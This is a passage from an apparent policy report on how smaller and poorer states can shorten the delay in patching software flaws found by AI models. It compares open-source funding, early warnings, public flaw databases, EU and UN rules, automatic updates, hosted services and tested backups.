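Z.ai fits this argument less well. CAISI reports that the company had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. A year later, it released the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. Investors can let a company spend more than it earns, and Z.ai could draw on China's engineers and computing power. Still, its example suggests that a model a few months behind the best may cost much less than the best one.

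Woodward and Rogoyski accept that older abilities quickly become cheaper to reproduce, and conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. Better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes about an eighth as much. But a state has little reason to build an older model for flaw-finding while it can download a newer one for free. Training its own makes sense mainly for a state that trusts no foreign developer or expects the downloads to stop.

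### Sharing machines within a region

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small states pool their resources, citing the EU's shared supercomputers and a machine in India with Emirati financing and chips from American companies. These examples show that states can share computing resources, but most are projects of large or rich states, so they don't show that ten poor states could do the same.

States can share machines more easily for finding flaws than for most other government uses of AI, because no state needs them all year. If ten states bought the 64 chips for $2.6 million and spent as much again on servers, cooling and installation, each would pay about $520,000 and could use the system for five weeks a year. A member could send two engineers with its code, keep the machines off the internet during the search, and wipe them before the next member arrived, so that the other members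 would never hold its list of flaws.

The host country would remain a weak point, because it controls the building and could tamper with the machines or refuse entry during a dispute. Buying the chips may also need American approval under the export rule of November 2026. The group should therefore keep copies of the weights in every member state, so that any of them could continue alone on rented machines.

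## What shortens the delay in countries without such models?

A country without Mythos can probably reduce its exposure most at the last step, by having vendors install patches automatically and keeping systems it cannot patch quickly off the public internet. Both measures are cheap and better supported by evidence than most alternatives. Warnings help only where somebody can act on them. Money for open-source repairs can help every country that uses the software, but the shortage is of people, and most of what Anthropic has committed is credit for running AI models.

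### Repairing software at the source

Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing and $4 million in donations, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. Of the donations, $2.5 million went to two open-source security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Struts, the software attackers exploited to break into Equifax.

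In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits. The fund is meant to pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work in ways other projects can copy, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of flaw. It was to begin with a few large pilot grants.

The credits therefore exceed the cash by about 34 to 1. Credits can be used to have a model draft a patch, but not to pay a maintainer to review it. If each of the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard took three and a half days to confirm and fix, as in the example of the small state's tax system, clearing them would take about 71 engineers working for a year. That would cost roughly $7 million, assuming $100,000 per engineer. The actual cost would be higher because outside engineers have to learn each project first, but still small compared with the $135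 million in credits.

Other companies have also contributed money. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from a group that included Anthropic and Amazon, though it is unclear whether this total includes Anthropic's $2.5 million. The evidence that earlier grants worked comes largely from the donors. For example, Amazon's Mark Ryland credits Alpha-Omega with enabling critical fixes across Node.js and PyPI, which many programmers use to build and share software.

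Some of the repairs are to software that poorer states use. The flaws with public records on Anthropic's dashboard include some in the Linux operating system, the PostgreSQL database, the Joomla website builder and LibreOffice, an alternative to Microsoft Office. All four are free, which makes them attractive to ministries with little money.

The clearest case is DHIS2, the health-data platform, which is used in 80 countries according to ICTworks, a website about technology in development work. The flaw Anthropic reported lets a logged-in user with access to a saved database query run other commands on the database, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-55084 Detail*. An attacker would therefore need a working login, which a stolen password could provide.

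DHIS2's developers released an emergency fix for a flaw in version 41 before they made the details public. *CVE-2026-55082*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says they also fixed a closely related flaw in three unsupported versions, in updates dated 9 June 2026. The public record of the first flaw appeared six weeks after those updates. So ministries on old versions got a repair that many vendors would not have offered, though there are no public figures on how many installed it.

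In its published accounts, Anthropic does not link this repair to the donations or the fund. ICTworks argues that donors celebrate the reach of tools like DHIS2 without paying to secure them. It cites a 2023 survey in which 66 per cent of nonprofit organisations called their cybersecurity programmes underfunded. A donor that pays for a national health system could include several years of patching in the grant, which would help the ministry even if no AI company took an interest in it.

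A newer effort, Akrites, tries to supply people as well as money. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June with companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its members run a shared team that works on fixes confidentially with maintainers. The team will also act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that nobody maintains. It promises fixes only for the latest version, so an office running an older one may have to upgrade first. Akrites invites organisations to join if they contribute engineers or money, which few poor governments can do, but those governments should still get the finished fixes.

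Searches can also keep finding flaws faster than maintainers fix them. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free regular scans. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that projects that opt in receive the model's findings without human review. This removes one delay but gives maintainers more to check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered its November totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own findings. By then, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, far more than they had patched, so unread reports explain only a small part of the backlog.

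Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. On the same day, it announced a programme that gives defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks on-site engineers as well as models. The programme is closer to what a small state needs, but Kovacs reports that it started with 11 firms.

### Warning national teams before the patch

A national CSIRT that hears of a flaw before the patch exists can find out which ministries run the product, call in staff and limit access to the most exposed systems, though it cannot remove the flaw. The main drawback is the risk of a leak, which could give attackers the same head start.

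Details of flaws that are shared before a patch is released can leak, as Microsoft has found. Since 2008, it has given selected security companies such details shortly before releasing patches, so that they can prepare their products to block attacks. In 2012, it expelled a Chinese company from this program for leaking information. In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at about the time Microsoft was sending partners the details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak, and the company later stopped giving some Chinese participants sample exploit code.

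If each team told about a flaw had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it (an illustrative figure), telling 20 teams would carry a 2 per cent risk of a leak, and telling 150 would carry a 14 per cent risk. The extra 130 teams would have to benefit enough to justify the added risk. Many would gain little, because their agencies don't run the product or they have nobody to act on the notice. A vendor could limit the risk by telling only the teams whose agencies are affected, and only a day or two before public disclosure.

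A vendor can also announce when a patch will come without describing the flaw. The makers of Drupal, a program for building websites, gave a week's public notice of an urgent fix in March 2018, and the OpenSSL project did the same in October 2022. Every country could have staff ready, and attackers learned little beyond the name of the product. These notices can be false alarms, though. OpenSSL first called its flaw critical, then lowered the rating on the day of release. Offices that prepare for several emergencies that never happen may ignore the next notice.

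Experiments suggest that warnings speed up patching modestly. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for vulnerable systems and emailed half of the network operators they identified. About 40 per cent of those they warned began patching within eight days, compared with 27 per cent of those they had not warned. In 2016, Frank Li and colleagues compared different ways of sending warnings. Detailed messages sent directly to a system's owner worked best and led an additional 11 per cent of contacts to fix the problem, but most contacts did nothing. Warnings sent through national CSIRTs were less effective.

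A CSIRT needs an up-to-date list of who runs each government system, or its warnings may never reach the person who can install the patch. Free services can supply some of the technical information. For example, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, scans the internet and sends daily reports of exposed systems to national CSIRTs in most countries. But a report that identifies only a network address is of little use if the CSIRT doesn't know which office the address belongs to.

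Legal restrictions can slow warnings too. In *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, Swire argues that laws requiring data to stay in a country can prevent defenders from sharing signs of an attack. He and a colleague earlier found that limits on cross-border data transfers would harm 13 of 14 main security controls in a widely used international standard. He recommends an explicit legal exception for cybersecurity. Swire works for a law firm whose clients may benefit from freer data transfers. His argument applies more to logs, which can contain personal data, than to patch warnings, which rarely do. A government could therefore share news of flaws at once and settle the harder privacy questions about logs later.

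### Public flaw databases

A small CSIRT depends heavily on the CVE programme and the National Vulnerability Database, two public services that the US government pays for. The database, run by the US standards agency NIST, rates the severity of flaws and lists the products they affect. Scanning tools can compare those lists with the software in an office.

Funding for the CVE programme came within hours of expiring in April 2025 before CISA extended the contract. The programme has continued, but the episode showed how much other countries rely on one government's budget.

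NIST is struggling to keep up with the flaws submitted to its database. Sonatype, which sells software security tools, reports in *The AI Vulnerability Storm* that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that in early 2026 they were about a third higher than a year earlier. In April 2026, NIST said it would give priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and to flaws in software that the US federal government uses and in certain critical software. It still lists other flaws but may not analyse them.

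This is reasonable for an American agency, but it can disadvantage software used mainly in poorer countries. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-55084 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026), a copy of the database record, lists the DHIS2 flaw as "Deferred", which means NIST has put off its own analysis. The severity rating came through GitHub, a website where developers share code.

Rich agencies can buy a commercial database or have analysts read the original advisories. A small office may rely on a free scanner, which may not report a flaw if NIST has not listed the affected products. The office could then wrongly believe it is safe.

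Public flaw databases and lists can partly substitute for such models. ENISA opened a European flaw database in 2025. CISA publishes a free list of flaws with evidence of attacks, which is the best starting point for a CSIRT that can follow only a few dozen flaws a month. But the list can miss attacks that nobody reported, and these may be common in countries with few investigators. If poorer states had to rely on several databases with different identifiers, they would also need more staff to match the entries.

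### The EU reporting duty and the UN norm

Since 11 September 2026 (TNW, 2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national CSIRT and ENISA, and the CSIRT normally passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold.

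This should help smaller EU members such as Malta or Latvia, which might otherwise hear of an attack much later than Germany. Countries outside the EU don't receive the reports. But the law also requires companies to tell affected users, and a company that prepares an advisory for Latvian customers could easily send it to Kenyan ones.

The duty is much narrower than China's, which also covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet, but it still gives governments information about unpatched flaws. In 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that this information would tempt spies and that governments could misuse it. The law allows a CSIRT to delay passing on a report for security reasons, but other countries then have to wait longer for the report. The duty has applied for less than three months, so it is too early to say whether users are getting patches sooner.

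A UN norm covers more countries but is much less demanding. In 2015, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by 11 voluntary norms, including one on encouraging responsible reporting of flaws and sharing information about remedies. The norm sets no deadline, and governments can endorse it while keeping flaws secret for spying. It gives a small state grounds to complain but no way to get the information. A UN directory of government contacts, opened in 2024, may be more useful because it helps a small state find the right official abroad during an attack.

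### Installing patches sooner

Automatic updates remove the need for someone in each office to notice a patch and decide to install it. In 2015, Antonio Nappa and colleagues published a study of 1,593 flaws in ten common programs on 8.4 million computers. They found that programs with automatic updates were patched significantly faster. The study did not focus on governments, but a ministry's laptops run many of the same kinds of program.

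Automatic updates cost little, since most large vendors already offer them. An office with a slow connection can download each update once and distribute it from a local server. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require many products sold in the EU to install security updates automatically by default. Vendors that sell the same version everywhere would bring this default to other countries too.

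Automatic updates can also spread damage quickly. Russian hackers distributed NotPetya through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program in 2017. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A government can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later. Slow patching is probably the greater danger for ordinary office computers, but customs servers and hospital equipment need more caution because a failed update can stop essential work.

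Hosted services shorten the delay further because the vendor installs every patch. When attackers exploited SharePoint in July 2025, organisations running it on their own servers were exposed, but Microsoft's hosted version was not affected. A ministry with one technician may therefore be safer using hosted email and document storage, but it needs a reliable internet connection and money for subscriptions, and it has to trust the provider.

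Relying on a hosted service also exposes a government to the provider's failures. In July 2024, ransomware at one technology company disrupted payments at nearly 300 small Indian banks, according to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*. In 2023, Chinese hackers read hosted Microsoft email at about 25 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. A government that puts everything with one provider replaces many small risks with one large one, so it should keep separate copies of its most important data.

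### India's 24-hour advice

In April 2026, India's CERT-In advised organisations to apply critical patches within 24 hours. Patching that quickly would have been enough to avoid the large PaperCut campaign.

Few small agencies could meet the deadline for every system. In the earlier example, even state A, which patches quickly, would patch only about 13 per cent of its systems in the first day. To patch 90 per cent within a day, a state would have to patch half of the remaining systems every seven hours. Keeping one person on duty at all times would take about five employees, allowing for leave, and many agencies have one or two.

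Advice to patch critical flaws within 24 hours is more realistic if "critical" means a flaw that attackers are already using, in a system that outsiders can reach. A small agency would probably face few such flaws in a month. It could treat those as emergencies, let ordinary computers update themselves and test other patches on a slower schedule. If it couldn't patch a critical flaw in time, it could block outside access to the affected system within the 24 hours.

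There are apparently no published figures on how many Indian agencies have met the deadline. The nearest evidence comes from the United States, where CISA has since 2021 set federal civilian agencies deadlines for fixing flaws that it lists as known to be used in attacks. In 2023, it reported that these agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Staff might have fixed flaws under attack faster even without deadlines, and CISA was evaluating its own rule. But the result suggests that a short list with a deadline can get governments to fix flaws faster, at least where a central agency checks compliance, which nobody did in England's health service before WannaCry.

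### Shared regional response teams

A shared team can give small countries specialists they need only occasionally. Australia has promised about A$26 million for teams that help Pacific island governments during cyber emergencies. In 2025 it sent one to Tonga, which could not easily have kept its own, after ransomware hit the country's health records system.

However, these teams mostly arrive after an attack. To shorten the patching delay beforehand, they would have to visit agencies routinely, list each agency's machines and help install overdue patches. This is probably more useful than emergency work, but no published study seems to compare the two.

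Several members may also need help at once. A regional team of ten could not visit them all during an attack as fast and widespread as the PaperCut campaign. The members should agree in advance whose hospitals or payment systems the team will help first. Otherwise the team is likely to go to the country that pays most.

### Living with unpatched systems

Some systems will stay unpatched whatever a government does, so it also needs ways to protect them. Anthropic recommended in May that organisations strengthen controls that do not depend on "any single patch landing in time", such as secure settings, a second login step and good logs. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* also proposes less internet exposure, emergency restrictions agreed in advance, and recovery that staff can verify.

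Reducing exposure often takes only staff time. In October 2026, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets and set some of them to extreme temperatures. No public evidence shows that AI was involved, and how the attackers got in is still unclear. France's national CSIRT advised owners to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet, check their settings and restore access through a protected network. The owners could do this without waiting for a patch. A ministry could protect a printer server or building control system in the same way.

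In the example of the invented states, if an exploit appears on day 1, taking half of slow-patching state B's systems off the public internet would halve their average exposure to outside attackers, about as much as patching twice as fast. The benefit would be smaller if an attacker got into one machine and moved to others, as happened in some of the PaperCut break-ins. Dividing the network into separate parts would make this spread harder.

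Emergency restrictions save time only if someone has the authority to impose them. A government could decide, for example, that its CSIRT's duty officer may block outside access to a vulnerable system for 72 hours without asking a minister. It would first have to list the services that must stay open, because cutting off a hospital's laboratory could do more harm than the flaw. Contractors may also need another safe way to access the system, or they may quietly restore the old connection.

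Eurasia Review accepts that a hurried update can interrupt an industrial process, and suggests using safe temporary limits while engineers test the patch. It also suggests measuring the time from a useful warning to a confirmed protection, whether that is a patch or a restriction. A government would learn more from this than from the share of patches installed by the end of the quarter.

Recovery matters because some attacks will succeed. When NotPetya hit the Danish shipping company Maersk in 2017, it destroyed nearly every copy of the data the company used to manage its network accounts. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected its server. Maersk was lucky, but a government can get the same protection cheaply by keeping an offline copy of its tax or health records.

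The common mistake with backups is never testing them. A ministry should try restoring a whole service at least once a year and time it. After an attack, it also has to check passwords and settings before reconnecting, since restarting a machine doesn't remove an intruder who still has a valid login. Costa Rica's tax and customs platforms were down for weeks, and no patch could have shortened the outage once the attackers had locked the files.

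### Money and people

The IMF mainly offers advice and training to finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. FinDev Gateway reports that its members strongly want help with cybersecurity rules for their financial sectors. Such help can improve how regulators supervise banks, but it does not include patching systems such as hospital servers. The IMF does not seem to publish a separate total for its spending on this advice and training.

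The World Bank can pay for equipment and staff. Bangladesh's response team for government services, for example, grew out of a digital development project for which the Bank lent $70 million. Only part of the money went to cybersecurity, so the total is a poor guide to what such a team costs. In 2021, the Bank also opened a trust fund that pays for cybersecurity assessments, advice and training, with support from Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands.

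The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, founded in 2015, mainly connects countries that want help with governments and organisations willing to provide it. It also supports a public catalogue of projects. This coordination can keep donors from funding the same workshop, but it does not guarantee funding for technicians' salaries.

Evaluations of this kind of aid usually count people trained, strategies written or teams established. These are easy to record and may be worthwhile, but they don't show whether ministries patch faster, and neither do the fast response times reported for Bangladesh's team.

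Training also loses value when people leave. If a programme trains 20 specialists and a quarter of those still in government leave each year, about eight will remain after three years. A donor might do more by paying part of ten salaries for five years than by training another 20 people. But many donors prefer projects with an end date, and a ministry may be unable to take over the salaries when the grant stops. Donors and ministries should therefore agree at the start on a gradual handover of the salaries.

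### The measures compared

| Measure | Step it shortens | Who must act | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and engineers for open-source projects | Checking reports and writing patches | AI companies, donors, maintainers | Moderate that people are the bottleneck; weak on the results of grants |
| Usage credits and free scans | Finding flaws and drafting patches | AI companies, maintainers | Strong for finding flaws; weak for getting them fixed |
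| Advance notice to national CSIRTs | Preparing for a patch | Vendors, CSIRTs | Weak for the benefit; some evidence of leaks |
| Direct warnings to system owners | Deciding to install | CSIRTs, scanning services | Moderate: experiments found modest gains |
| Public flaw databases | Identifying affected systems | The United States, the EU, CSIRTs | Good reasons, but no measured effect on patching |
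| EU reporting duty | Learning of attacks | Vendors, EU governments | Too early to judge |
| UN norm | Reporting flaws and sharing remedies | All governments | Very weak |
| Automatic updates | Installing | Vendors, agencies | Fairly strong for ordinary computers, not specific to governments |
| Hosted services | Installing | Vendors, agencies | Moderate: clear cases of faster protection, but also of shared failures |
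| Short lists of urgent flaws with deadlines | Installing | Governments with authority over their agencies | Moderate for US agencies; unknown for small states |
| Regional response teams | Recovery, and installation if they make routine visits | Neighbouring states, donors | Weak: individual cases |
| Less internet exposure and agreed emergency restrictions | None; they protect systems while they wait for a patch | Agencies, contractors, CSIRTs | Moderate: individual cases and sound engineering reasons |
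| Offline copies and tested recovery | None; they limit the harm after an attack | Agencies | Moderate: individual cases |
| Training and long-term salaries | All steps, indirectly | Donors, finance ministries | Weak: few evaluations measure patching |
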